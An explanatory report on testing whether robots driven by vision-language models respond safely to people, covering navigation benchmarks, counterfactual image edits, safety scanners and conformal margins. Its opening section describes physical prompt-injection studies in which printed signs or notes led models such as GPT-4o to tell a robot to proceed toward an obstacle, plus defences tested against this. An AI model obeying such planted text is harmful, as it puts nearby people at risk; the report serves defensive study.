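Vision-language models (VLMs) can read, so a written sign may change what they tell a robot to do. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed one robotic vehicle in front of another, so the right command for the rear vehicle was to stop. They put up a printed sign telling it to go on, and gave the models photos from its camera.

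| Model | Wrongly chose "proceed", no sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

In one example, GPT-4o described the vehicle in front and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to proceed. The model had apparently detected the obstacle, so better visual grounding alone wouldn't prevent this error. The obstacle wasn't a person. The researchers didn't test a defence.

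Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested defences against prompt injection in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They gave three vision-language models photos of a real table with a printed note on it and asked them to plan how a robot arm should sort fruit. The results table shows how often the models followed the note.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
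|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Have the model check the plan in a separate call | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Cover all text in the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Notes that claimed some authority misled GPT-4o and Gemini in 57 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on the command, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never did. Each model faced 1,800 attack trials, but these covered only 180 different combinations, each repeated ten times. The percentages refer to the models' plans, since no robot arm carried them out.

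Covering all text was the most effective defence, but it would hide a "wet floor" sign. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) presents a defence that tries to separate useful warnings from irrelevant text. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, an unprotected GPT-4o agent ignored a warning about wet paint and refused a harmless task because of words in a nearby artwork. With the defence, the agent handled both situations correctly. Two examples can't show how reliable the method is, but the artwork case shows that text can mislead a robot even when nobody intends it to.

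### Attacks compared with ordinary failures

Researchers carried out the attacks described here in tests, but ordinary failures have already happened on pavements. In one of the Chicago bus shelter crashes, a Serve robot reportedly failed to detect the glass, according to the AI Incident Database. Coco, another operator, told Government Technology that its bus shelter crash was the first collision of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries.

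Clothing patterned to fool a detector is probably a small part of the risk to passers-by, because designing it usually requires detailed knowledge of the detector. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), for instance, assumes an attacker with complete knowledge of the model, although the patches may also work on other models. The wearer is also the person most at risk.

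Suppose a robot passes 100,000 people, 3,000 of them children, and misses 20 per cent of the children, or 600. If it misses 96 per cent of people in adversarial clothing, 625 of the 100,000 would have to wear such clothing for it to miss as many of them.

Misleading signs are a more realistic concern for robots that use a vision-language model (VLM) to steer. Some of the notes that worked were short, plain sentences, and one sign on a lamp post could affect every robot that passes until someone takes it down.

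## How can a test show that a robot's behaviour depends on the people around it?

A robot can do well in a navigation test without responding to people, because many tests include no people or don't measure what happens to them. In vision-and-language navigation, researchers usually report how often a robot following written directions reaches the goal, how efficient its route is and how closely it follows a reference route. If the shortest route is 10 metres long and the robot travels 12, its efficiency score is 10 / 12 = 0.83, whether or not it scraped along a wall.

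### Successful runs with collisions

In *Successful but Unsafe* (October 2026), Pham, Luong and Le introduced VLN-SAFE, a benchmark that also counts contact with walls and furniture. They tested six published agents (programs that steer a simulated robot) on 1,839 sets of directions in scanned buildings. A run counted as a success if the agent stopped within 3 metres of the goal.

| Agent | Success, sliding allowed | Successful runs with contact | Success, obstacles stop the robot |
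|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 56.8% | 31.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 50.5% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 40.2% | 41.5% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 38.5% | 27.7% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 40.9% | 12.1% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 41.5% | 10.4% |

OmniNav reached the goal most often and had the largest share of successful runs with contact. The first contact typically came between a third and just under half of the way through a run, rather than on arrival.

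"Contact" here means that the simulator shortened a forward step because the robot's body would otherwise have left the free space. It doesn't measure force or damage.

By default the simulator, Habitat, lets a robot slide along whatever it hits. Suppose a robot touching a wall tries to move 25 centimetres forward at an angle of 30 degrees to the wall. The simulator moves it 25 × cos 30° = 21.7 centimetres along the wall, where a real robot might get stuck. Some researchers' software registers a collision only when the robot fails to move, so it would overlook this one. In VLN-SAFE, that method missed the contact in 78 to 88 per cent of the runs with contact.

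When Pham and colleagues made obstacles stop the robot, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, and OmniNav dropped from first place to third. Of the papers they surveyed that report standard results, only three state whether obstacles stopped the robot.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues ran nine navigation models on a real robot and in a simulated copy of the same laboratory. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, largely because the models had learned to take shortcuts in the simulator by sliding. Changing a few of the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844. According to *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), researchers who train robots to find a place from a photograph now usually switch sliding off, but one published method had left it on.

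### A guard that blocks risky steps

Pham and colleagues also built a guard that checks each forward step before the robot takes it. The guard blocks a step if the robot has already tried it from the same position and barely moved, or if the depth images show an obstacle within 5 centimetres of where the robot's body would end up. It then turns the robot to the nearest clear direction, moves it one step and returns control to the agent. After three depth-based blocks in a row, the guard allows steps that fail the depth check so that the robot doesn't get trapped.

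These are the results when obstacles stop the robot. The last column is calculated from the paper's figure for the share of all runs that were successful and free of contact.

| Agent | Success without → with guard | Collision steps per run | Successful runs with contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5% → 57.4% | 18.1 → 3.2 | 42% → 32% |
| ETPNav | 41.5% → 52.2% | 21.1 → 3.0 | 32% → 27% |
| OmniNav | 31.4% → 60.7% | 18.7 → 7.1 | 48% → 56% |
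| StreamVLN | 27.7% → 50.1% | 201.5 → 6.8 | 18% → 41% |
| CMA | 12.1% → 24.7% | 299.8 → 6.3 | 23% → 49% |

The guard removed 62 to 98 per cent of collision steps, and every agent reached the goal more often. But for three of the five agents, a larger share of the successful runs included contact, probably because the guard freed robots that would otherwise have stayed stuck after a collision, and their runs now count as successes. Robots rarely get stuck when sliding is allowed. With sliding, the guard halved the share of ETP-R1's successful runs that included contact, from 42 to 21 per cent, and left its success rate almost unchanged.

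The guard doesn't use the agents' own scores for possible moves, because those scores predicted collisions poorly. Pham and colleagues measured how often a signal ranks a decision that leads to a collision above one that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.30 to 0.67 for the agents' scores and 0.76 to 0.83 for the depth measurements. The agents may still hold information about obstacles internally, but the researchers did not test this.

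VLN-SAFE contains no moving people, and its rules would allow a robot to pass 6 centimetres from someone's legs. The researchers have not tested the guard on a physical robot.

### Adding moving people

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HA-VLN 2.0*, put 910 animated people into simulated versions of 90 buildings, where they climb stairs, pace while on the phone or chat in groups. The directions mention them too. Despite its name, the benchmark's "total collision rate" is an average count per run:

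TCR = average over all runs of (time steps with a collision − encounters with people on the reference route)

If a robot has five collision steps on a route with two such encounters, its run contributes three. The "collision rate" is the share of runs with at least one collision left after this subtraction, divided by the share of directions that people affect. The paper describes a collision as an overlap between the robot and a person, but its formula counts collisions "within 1 m of a human", so some of those counted may be close passes without contact.

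Agents that jump between fixed viewpoints succeeded much less often on this benchmark than on the older one without people.

| Agent | Success without people | Success with people | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREVALENT | 63% | 33% | 0.81 |
| Airbert | 62% | 36% | 0.83 |
| OSCAR | 59% | 34% | 0.78 |
| NavCoT | 40% | 23% | 0.85 |
| Speaker-Follower | 35% | 21% | 0.72 |

Part of this drop comes from stricter scoring, because a run with people counts as a success only if it has no collisions left after the subtraction. The directions are also harder to follow, averaging 112 words instead of 27. Results for BEVBert, an agent that moves in small steps, help separate these effects. Its success rate was 37 per cent without people, 29 per cent with people and the old directions, and 21 per cent with people and the new directions. The researchers had trained it for each setting. Half of its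 drop therefore came with the new directions. The paper also gives PREVALENT's success without people as 48 per cent in another comparison, so the size of that agent's drop is uncertain.

Like sliding, infrequent checks can hide collisions in a simulation. When the simulator checked for collisions only at the end of each step, lengthening BEVBert's steps from 25 centimetres to 1 metre cut its collision rate from 0.55 to 0.26, because the robot was in effect jumping past people. When the simulator checked every 25 centimetres, the collision rate with 1-metre steps was 0.94, and almost no run succeeded.

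The researchers also tested a four-legged robot in real offices, living rooms, hallways and lobbies. Their best agent succeeded in 44 per cent of runs without people and 18 per cent with two to four volunteers moving about.

An agent with better information about people does somewhat better on the benchmark. *HCSG* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a person detector, forecasts of how people will move, and a vision-language model that describes what they are doing. Success rose to 24 per cent, and the collision rate fell by about a third compared with the best earlier agent.

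None of these scores shows whether an agent responds to people differently from other moving obstacles. To test this, Dong and colleagues replaced the people with cylinders, and BEVBert's average number of collision steps fell from 5.11 to 3.25. They conclude that agents don't treat people merely as generic moving obstacles. The result doesn't establish this, because even an agent that ignored both people and cylinders would have hit the cylinders less often if they took up less space than a walking person or moved less.

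### Ways to test for dependence on people

The most direct test compares the robot's behaviour across a counterfactual pair, two situations that differ only in something about the person. Other methods examine the model's internals or ask it questions. Each method supports different conclusions.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Whether the output depends on the image at all | Which part of the image matters |
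| Remove the person | Whether the path depends on what was in that place | Whether the model distinguishes people from other obstacles |
| Move the person | Whether the path changes with the person's position | Whether an object would have had the same effect |
| Replace the person with an object | Whether the path differs between people and objects | Whether the robot leaves either of them enough room |
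| Change clothing or lighting | Whether irrelevant details affect the path | Whether the person affects it |
| Ask for the person's location | Whether the model can locate the person | Whether it uses the location |
| Inspect attention or a heat map | Which parts of the image a chosen measure ranks highly | Whether changing those parts would change the movement |
| Probe internal activations | Whether they contain information about the person | Whether the movement depends on that information |
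| Run the robot with people or dummies | What the whole robot does in those situations | Which sensor or cue was responsible |

Asadi and colleagues removed the image and found that some models still described one. Wang and colleagues tested OmniVLA by replacing pedestrians with objects.

Some of these tests are informative only in combination. A model that ignores everyone passes the clothing test, because its path never changes. If a model's path does change when a person is removed from the image, the model may be sensitive to any change in the image. Researchers therefore need to compare the effect of removing the person with that of an irrelevant edit.

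### Erasing a pedestrian from real images

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared how six driving models responded to two edits of real street images with a pedestrian near the car's path. One edit erased the pedestrian, and the other made the image look as if it had been taken at night. The correct path often changes when a pedestrian disappears, but it should stay the same when only the light changes.

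In most of the 246 main test scenes, the car was standing still, so it did not need to react. The researchers therefore also gave the models an input speed of 4 or 8 metres per second. They selected the 787 cases in which the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of where that person went. They counted a response as avoidance if both the path shift and the increase in average clearance were at least half a metre when the pedestrian was visible. Only 15 cases, or 1.9 per cent, qualified.

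In a separate set of street images, the researchers compared how often the planned paths hit the pedestrian at 8 metres per second.

| Model | Planned distance compared with the human driver | Collisions, pedestrian visible | Collisions, pedestrian erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
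| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 40.5% | 36.6% |

If the models were steering or braking for the pedestrian, erasing that person should have caused many more collisions. The largest increase was 3 percentage points, and two models collided slightly less often. DiffusionDrive had few collisions mainly because it planned to drive only half as far as the human driver. In every model, changing the scene to night moved the planned path at least twice as far, on average, as erasing the pedestrian did.

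The test has weaknesses. Telling a model that a stationary car is moving gives it conflicting information, especially if it receives several successive images, as AutoVLA does. SimLingo was trained in a simulator, so its poor results may be partly due to unfamiliar images. The models also only planned paths and did not drive a car. But a model that relied heavily on seeing the pedestrian should still have shown more than these tiny differences.

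### How editing adds its own cues

When software erases a person from an image, it has to invent the background behind them. The new patch may be blurrier than its surroundings, or the person's shadow may remain on the pavement. Moving someone is harder, because a person moved from 3 metres away to 6 must become half as tall in the image, with their feet still on the ground.

A model or probe may respond to these traces instead of to the person's absence, especially if researchers edit only the images without people, as in the probe tests on OmniVLA.

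Yang and colleagues checked their edited images in two ways. They ran a separate person detector, which found the pedestrian in all of the original images but in only 8.5 per cent of those from which the pedestrian had been erased. They also pasted filled-in patches onto empty road to measure how much the models reacted to the editing alone. This reaction was 5 to 17 per cent as large as the effect of erasing a pedestrian. If a robot has several sensors, the edits also have to match across them. The researchers deleted the pedestrian's lidar points for the one model that used lidar, and left out scenes in which a second camera showed the same person.

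Another remedy is to edit both images of a pair. Researchers can erase a person from a photograph, then paste the same person back into one copy and a bollard into the other. Both copies will contain traces of editing, though the traces may still differ.

Physical trials avoid the problem. A robot can approach the same doorway several times, with a person, an object of similar size or nothing in the way. A dummy allows runs that would be too dangerous for a volunteer, but it doesn't step aside or shift its weight as a person does before walking off.

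A robot can also do well in a trial because another sensor, such as a laser scanner, stops it, in which case its good record is little evidence that its vision model works. *CHOP* (2026) describes trials in which pedestrians approached a four-legged robot that had no backup system for avoiding obstacles. The distance between them therefore depended on the navigation model and on whatever the pedestrians did to avoid the robot.

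### Why heat maps can mislead

A heat map colours the parts of an image that a chosen measure ranks as important to a model's output. Different measures can produce different maps of the same image, so a bright patch over a pedestrian may not show that the model used the pedestrian.

*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) compares several such measures for a robot arm closing a jar. Attention-based maps spread widely over irrelevant background, while a measure based on altering the input highlighted the gripper and the lid.

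Even an accurate map can be hard to interpret. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) notes that image models often store information about the whole scene at positions corresponding to parts of the picture with little detail, such as blank wall. A bright patch over a wall on the map may therefore mark where the model stores information about a person standing elsewhere.

When a map highlights the parts of an image that seem to influence a robot's action, researchers can check it by hiding those parts and measuring how much the action changes. *VLA-Trace* reports that hiding the robot's own arm impaired one model, OpenVLA, more than hiding the object it was supposed to pick up. It also reports that hiding the background lowered the average success of every model tested. Some of the harm may come from masking making the image look unnatural, rather than from the loss of what was hidden.

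### Scoring the label and the location together

Rudas and Kuzmenko scored danger labels and bounding boxes separately. A joint score would count a dangerous image as correct only if the model both flags the danger and locates the person who causes it. Suppose a model processes 100 dangerous images with these results:

| | Right person located | Right person not located |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as dangerous | 40 | 40 |
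| Not flagged | 10 | 10 |

The model flags 80 of the 100 images, so its recall is 80 per cent. It gets both the label and the person right in only 40 images, so the joint score is 40 per cent. A robot that relied on this model to steer around people would have the information it needs in fewer than half of the dangerous situations.

The joint score doesn't show whether the model uses the person's location to choose the label. In this example, the model locates the right person in half of the images it flags and half of those it doesn't, so the two outputs are unrelated. If the bottom row were 2 and 18, recall and the joint score would stay the same, but the model would locate the right person in half of the flagged images and only 10 per cent of the others. That would suggest a link, though a clearly visible person might make both tasks easier. Researchers should therefore publish all four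 counts.

Testers also need to decide in advance who counts as the right person. If two people are equally close to the robot, a box around either of them should count as correct. The test must also include safe images, because a joint score, like recall, doesn't penalise false alarms.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a model catches every dangerous case in a test. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the model misses a share p of such cases, the probability of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record 5 per cent of the time:

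(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

Rudas and Kuzmenko's test has 222 high-danger images. A model that caught all of them could still have a miss rate of up to 3 / 222, or about 1.4 per cent. At that rate, a robot with 500 such encounters a day could miss about seven people. Showing that a model misses fewer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a miss.

The approximation is poor for very small tests, but the exact formula still works. Wang and colleagues tested the retrained model in five runs with a pedestrian and recorded no collisions, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to 45 per cent.

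The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Images from one video are not, because misses tend to come in runs. A common correction is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

where m is the number of images per encounter and r is how strongly the results within an encounter are correlated, from 0 to 1. If the 222 images showed 37 encounters with six images each, and r were 0.5, they would be worth 222 / 3.5, or about 63 independent trials. The upper limit on the miss rate would rise from 1.4 to 4.7 per cent.

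The real images came from JRDB, which has only 54 recordings, and some of those were used for training. If each remaining recording counted as a single trial, the limit would therefore be at least 3 / 54, or 5.6 per cent. One recording can show many different people, so the appropriate limit is lower than that, but it is still above 1.4 per cent. Neither figure applies to people or places that aren't in the recordings.

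Testing whether a model responds to people can take more data than the size of a benchmark suggests, because only some images require a response. Yang and colleagues needed just 14 images to establish that lighting affected every driving model more than the pedestrian did. For five of the six models, they estimate that it would take between 57 and 1,326 images to show whether seeing the pedestrian made the model's path any safer.

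### Does it matter why a robot behaves safely?

Some engineers would say that a test should measure only behaviour, such as the robot's speed, clearance and collisions when people are present, because a robot's movements are what hurt people. A laser scanner can protect people without recognising them as people. On this view, a robot that keeps well away from everything shouldn't fail a safety test just because its heat map highlights the wrong part of the image.

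Some evidence supports this position. Yang and colleagues checked which measurements predicted how well the six driving models would keep clear of pedestrians in a different dataset. A simple count of planned collisions with pedestrians predicted the models' ranking about as well as the best test with edited images, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.83. The general leaderboard score barely predicted it, with a correlation of 0.09. With only six models these figures are rough, but they suggest that measuring the right behaviour matters more than whether a test measures behaviour or mechanism.

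Engineers can test a robot in only a few of the situations it will meet. To predict how it will behave in the others, they have to assume something about why it behaved well in the tests. DiffusionDrive rarely hit pedestrians because it planned short paths, so an update that made it drive further could make it hit more of them. Engineers couldn't predict this from its collision record alone. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues argue that a successful run by a robot arm can't show whether the robot followed the instruction or inferred the task from the scene.

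Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, studied a safety score that compares each image from a simulated car with captions describing safe and dangerous driving. The score began to fall about 20 steps before a collision, but they conclude that it mostly measured how closely the image resembled an ordinary view of a car on a racetrack, rather than the approach of an obstacle. It fell much more when the nearest obstacle was far away than when it was close, and it still fell when they changed the safe captions to their opposites.

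Other researchers use such scores to train driving models. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the score with a constant during training in a second simulator, the rate of catastrophic failures was about the same as with the real score. Better driving after training with such a score therefore does not prove that the score detects hazards.

Proving what causes a movement requires changing the suspected cause and checking whether the movement changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) applies this standard to driving models that write a plan before they act. If the plan controls the car, changing "keep lane" to "turn right" should make the car turn right. Observing that plans and movements usually agree doesn't prove that the plan controls the car.

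The two positions are closer than they seem, because erasing a person and comparing the robot's paths also tests its behaviour. An operator without access to the model's internal activations can run a physical version of this test by sending the robot through the same doorway with a person, a bollard or nothing in the way, and comparing its speed and clearance in each case.

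## What protects people when the vision model is wrong?

Many robots in factories and warehouses have a separate sensor, usually a safety laser scanner, that can stop the wheels regardless of what the vision model detects. The scanner doesn't need to recognise a person, because it stops the robot when anything solid comes too close.

### How a protective zone works

The scanner sends out pulses of invisible light, and a rotating mirror spreads them into a horizontal fan. The scanner times the reflections to measure the distance in each direction many times a second. An engineer defines a protective zone within the fan. If something enters the zone, the scanner's output switches off and the robot brakes. Many robots also have a larger warning zone in which they slow down. The navigation software can't override the stop.

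The zone has to be longer when the robot moves faster. This example assumes that the scanner and brakes react within 0.2 seconds, the robot decelerates at 1 metre per second squared, and the engineer adds a margin of 0.2 metres.

| Speed | Travel before braking | Braking distance | Zone length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.13 m | 0.43 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 0.90 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.30 m | 1.13 m | 1.63 m |

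A safety-rated sensor has a specified rate of dangerous failures. Engineers grade safety functions in performance levels from a to e, and safety laser scanners typically reach level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The manufacturer calculates this rate from the failure rates of the parts and from the scanner's self-checks. If a self-check fails, the robot stops.

The sensor matters more for protecting people than the type of robot. In an article on the revised standard for industrial robots, ELE Times reports the view that any robot can work alongside people with the right external equipment, such as a laser scanner.

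### What a scanner misses

The rating covers faults in the device. It doesn't promise that every part of every person will be in the zone.

Most scanners measure at a single height, often around 20 centimetres above the floor. At that height they detect only a table's four thin legs, so a tall robot may drive its upper half into the tabletop. They also miss a hand lying on the floor, which is below the scan, and the upper body of someone leaning over a counter, which is above it. Because laser light passes through glass, the robot may fail to stop for a glass door, or stop for a person who is safely behind one.

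A scanner that can't recognise people also stops the robot for things that don't matter, such as a plastic bag or heavy rain. In a narrow corridor, the walls may lie inside the zone. Engineers can shrink the zone, but then they have to slow the robot down.

The zone lengths in the table allow only for the robot's own movement, so they protect someone standing still. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second would still be moving at about 1.1 metres per second when it hit someone walking towards it. A warning zone helps if it starts early enough.

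A wheeled robot can stop by cutting power to its motors and applying its brakes, but a four-legged or humanoid robot that loses power may collapse, possibly onto the person who triggered the stop. To stop safely, it has to keep its motors running and hold a stable posture, so the software that balances it becomes part of the safety system.

### Three roles for a vision-language model

The consequences of a VLM's error depend on whether the model advises the robot on manners, acts as an additional monitor, or is the robot's only means of perceiving people.

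| Role | What the model can change | If it misses a person | If it raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Route and speed, within limits | The robot is rude, or the scanner stops it | A detour |
| Additional monitor | It can only slow or stop the robot | Protection is the same as without the model | A delay |
| Sole perceiver | Everything | Nothing else may prevent a collision | A delay or a sudden stop |

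A vision model is useful as an adviser because a scanner can't tell a queue from a wall and acts only at the last moment. A model that recognises the queue can guide the robot around it early, when an answer that takes a second or two is still useful. VLN-SAFE divides the work in a similar way, with a guard that can use depth measurements to block any step the navigation agent proposes. But if the model's advice is often wrong, the robot will routinely make emergency stops, which don't fully protect someone who is walking.

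An additional monitor may recognise hazards the scanner misses, such as a tabletop, a glass door, or a ball rolling out from behind a parked car with a child likely to follow. If the monitor can never cancel a stop or raise the robot's speed limit, people are no worse off when it misses something than they would be without it, unless engineers have relied on it to justify a smaller protective zone. False alarms may also cause so many delays that an operator switches the monitor off, much as Uber disabled its test car's emergency braking. In Farooq and colleagues' study, InternVL wrongly flagged at least 24 per cent of safe frames in one setting.

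The best argument for using only cameras is cost. A safety laser scanner usually costs thousands of dollars, and a robot may need two to cover all sides, while a simple camera module costs tens of dollars. Cheaper robots could replace more vans and mopeds, which are far more dangerous than the robots. A 30-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre per second has 15 joules of kinetic energy, while a 2-tonne van at 8 metres per second has 64,000. Cameras also cover more than one height.

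Using only a colour camera to save money may be a mistake, though. In ablation tests of HCSG, the navigation system by Xu and colleagues, the collision rate in unfamiliar simulated buildings was 0.56 with colour images only, 0.46 with depth only and 0.40 with both. This supports adding a depth camera, which is much cheaper than a safety scanner.

It is also very hard to prove that a model is reliable enough to work alone. If a robot passes 50 people an hour, one dangerous failure per million hours is one in 50 million encounters. Showing this by testing would take about 150 million encounters without a dangerous failure. Scanner manufacturers don't run such tests either. They can calculate a scanner's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for a large neural network.

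Some camera-based sensors are certified for safety use. Pilz's SafetyEYE monitors a work area with cameras mounted overhead, and SICK's safeVisionary2, a depth camera small enough for a mobile robot, is certified to performance level c, one level below a typical safety scanner. Both measure where surfaces are and check whether something has entered a zone. Their certificates therefore don't cover whether a learned model can reliably recognise people.

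### When both layers miss the same person

Suppose a camera system misses 5 per cent of people and a scanner misses 1 per cent. The chance that both miss someone is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(scanner misses, given that the camera missed)

If the failures are independent, the last term is 1 per cent, and the result is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 5 people in 10,000. If the camera also misses everyone the scanner misses, the result is 1 per cent, or 100 people in 10,000.

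Failures can be linked even if neither sensor affects the other, because some situations are hard for both. In this invented example, 500 of 10,000 encounters happen in difficult conditions, and the failures are independent within each row.

| Conditions | People | Camera misses | Scanner misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 250 | 50 | about 1 |
| Difficult | 500 | 250 | 50 | 25 |
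| All | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | about 26 |

The overall miss rates are still 5 and 1 per cent, but the number of people missed by both layers is five times what multiplying those rates predicts. Almost all of those people are in the difficult conditions.

Dense fog, heavy spray and mud on the front of the robot can affect cameras and lasers at the same time. Neither sensor can detect someone behind a parked van until they step out. A person who has fallen beside a rear wheel may be outside the camera's view and partly below the area the laser scans. The safety layers can also share a power supply or a speed measurement, and an error in the measured speed can select the wrong protective zone.

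Two programs that use the same camera are even less independent. The VLM in VLM-Social-Nav, for instance, usually can't catch a person the detector missed, because the detector's output determines when the VLM runs. A pressure-sensitive bumper is a more independent last layer of protection because it doesn't depend on light. It works only after contact, so the robot has to move slowly enough for that contact to be harmless.

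### Training a model to describe positions

Better models would make every layer that uses them more reliable. In *AutoSpatial*, Kong, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter VLM to describe where pedestrians are and where they are going. A program generated most of the training answers from recordings in which people's positions were known. It divided the view into five sectors, distance into five bands, and movement into eight compass directions plus standing still. The researchers added 72 answers written by hand for complicated scenes.

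The researchers then tested the model on 573 images with 1,542 pedestrians. An exact answer scored 1, and a near miss, such as "north-east" for "north", scored 0.5.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.376 |
| 72 hand-written answers | 0.404 |
| Automatic answers only | 0.680 |
| Both | 0.710 |

The automatic answers account for nearly all of the improvement in describing positions. The hand-written ones helped more with choosing an action, based on marks from the three AI models.

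This method takes few resources and makes a model much better at describing a scene, but the descriptions are too coarse for deciding when to brake. The nearest distance band, "very close", covers everything under 3 metres, so someone 2.9 metres away gets the same label as someone about to be hit. Kong and colleagues also don't explain whether the training and test images came from separate recordings. If they didn't, some test images may have been nearly identical to training images. The researchers used single images and didn't run the model on a robot.

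### Reasoning explicitly about people

HCSG gives a navigation agent forecasts of how people will move and a vision-language model's descriptions of those people. When the robot detects someone, it pauses and collects six images to produce the forecasts and descriptions. The agent then combines these with its map before choosing where to go next.

Xu and colleagues removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. In unfamiliar buildings, the collision rate was 0.48 without predicted paths, posture or the vision-language model's descriptions. It fell to 0.41 with predicted paths, 0.40 with posture as well, and 0.36 with all three. Predicted paths and posture, which don't require a language model, therefore accounted for two thirds of the improvement.

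On a real robot in an office, HCSG succeeded in 41 of 50 trials and an earlier agent, BEVBert, in 19. When a pedestrian appeared from behind a corner, HCSG succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and BEVBert in 2. The paper doesn't report how many of the failures were collisions. HCSG also relies on a detector to find people first. If the detector misses someone, the agent continues as if that person weren't there.

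Neither HCSG nor SALSA's retraining provides a stop that works when a person goes undetected. HCSG changes the information an agent has about people, and the retraining changed how a model's path responds to them.

### Changing the prompt

*Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (Xiao and Yamasaki, 2026) tested whether different instructions help a model choose better actions. Some prompts asked the model to explain its reasoning, and some told it to compete against humans, other AI systems or its past self.

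On 60 test images, GPT-4o chose the expected action 55 per cent of the time with no system prompt, 50 per cent with a plain description of its job, and 63 per cent when told to explain its reasoning and compete against humans. The best prompt got five more images right than no prompt. If researchers choose the best of ten prompts using the same images they report, its score will be partly luck. On a second set of 160 images, the best prompt from the first set raised accuracy only from 53 to 56 per cent.

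The effect was larger for some small models the researchers had fine-tuned. The accuracy of one, built on TinyLlama, rose from 37.5 to 56.3 per cent on the larger set when the prompt asked it to explain what it perceived and compete against its past self. When the prompt instead named other AI systems as the rival, accuracy was 26.9 per cent.

The word "rival" in a prompt has nothing to do with what is in front of the robot. If changing that word can halve a model's accuracy, engineers should test each new prompt as they would a new version of the software. Xiao and Yamasaki found that their prompts improved the models' choice of actions more than their descriptions of the scene, but they didn't test whether the models had located the people.

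### Falling back when the model is unsure

Another option is to let the model steer only when it is confident, and otherwise have the robot slow down, stop or call a human operator. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which wasn't always true of InternVL in Farooq and colleagues' study.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's errors on known cases to set a safety margin for new ones. It doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate.

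Suppose a system estimates how far away people are. Engineers record 99 separate encounters, measure the true distances, and calculate an error for each:

error = estimated distance − true distance

A large positive error is dangerous, because the person is closer than the robot's software assumes. The engineers sort the errors from smallest to largest and choose the one at position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

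where n is the number of encounters and α is the share of failures they accept. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th error is 0.8 metres, the software subtracts 0.8 metres from every new estimate, so it treats someone who appears to be 2.5 metres away as being at 1.7. If that is less than the robot needs to stop, the robot slows down.

The method relies on the new encounter being of the same kind as the 99 recorded ones. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the error is among the lowest 95, in which case the person is no closer than the corrected estimate. This holds however poor the model is, though a poorer model gets a larger margin.

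The assumption, called exchangeability, is that reordering the recorded and new encounters wouldn't change how probable they are. It is easy to violate, for example by recording the encounters by day and then running the robot at night, or by moving the robot from an office to a school. Ninety-nine consecutive images of one person don't count as 99 encounters. Even the new margin can break the assumption, because a robot that slows down earlier meets people in different positions.

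The guarantee is also an average over all encounters. If 40 of 1,000 people are children, the method could fail for all of them and still stay within its permitted 50 failures. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for children, but they need enough recorded encounters with children to do so, and the software has to recognise a child to apply that margin.

When the detector misses a person, there is no estimated distance to correct, so the engineers have to count the miss as an infinite error. If the detector missed 6 of the 99 people, the 95th smallest error is infinite, and no finite margin gives the 95 per cent guarantee. Leaving out the misses would produce a reassuring margin that applies only to people the system has found.

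Finally, 95 per cent is far too low if the method is a robot's only protection. To reach a failure rate of one in 10,000, it needs at least 9,999 recorded encounters. The method is more useful for deciding when to trust an advisory model's output than for replacing a scanner.

### International standards

The applicable safety standard depends on where the robot works. For service robots, it is ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. Its planned replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial robots and takes into account the conditions under which they touch people. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025, and it was still in the approval phase in June 2026.

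ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023), covers driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots. It requires the function that detects people to reach performance level d. ISO notes that safety also depends significantly on the condition of the operating zone, not just on the vehicle.

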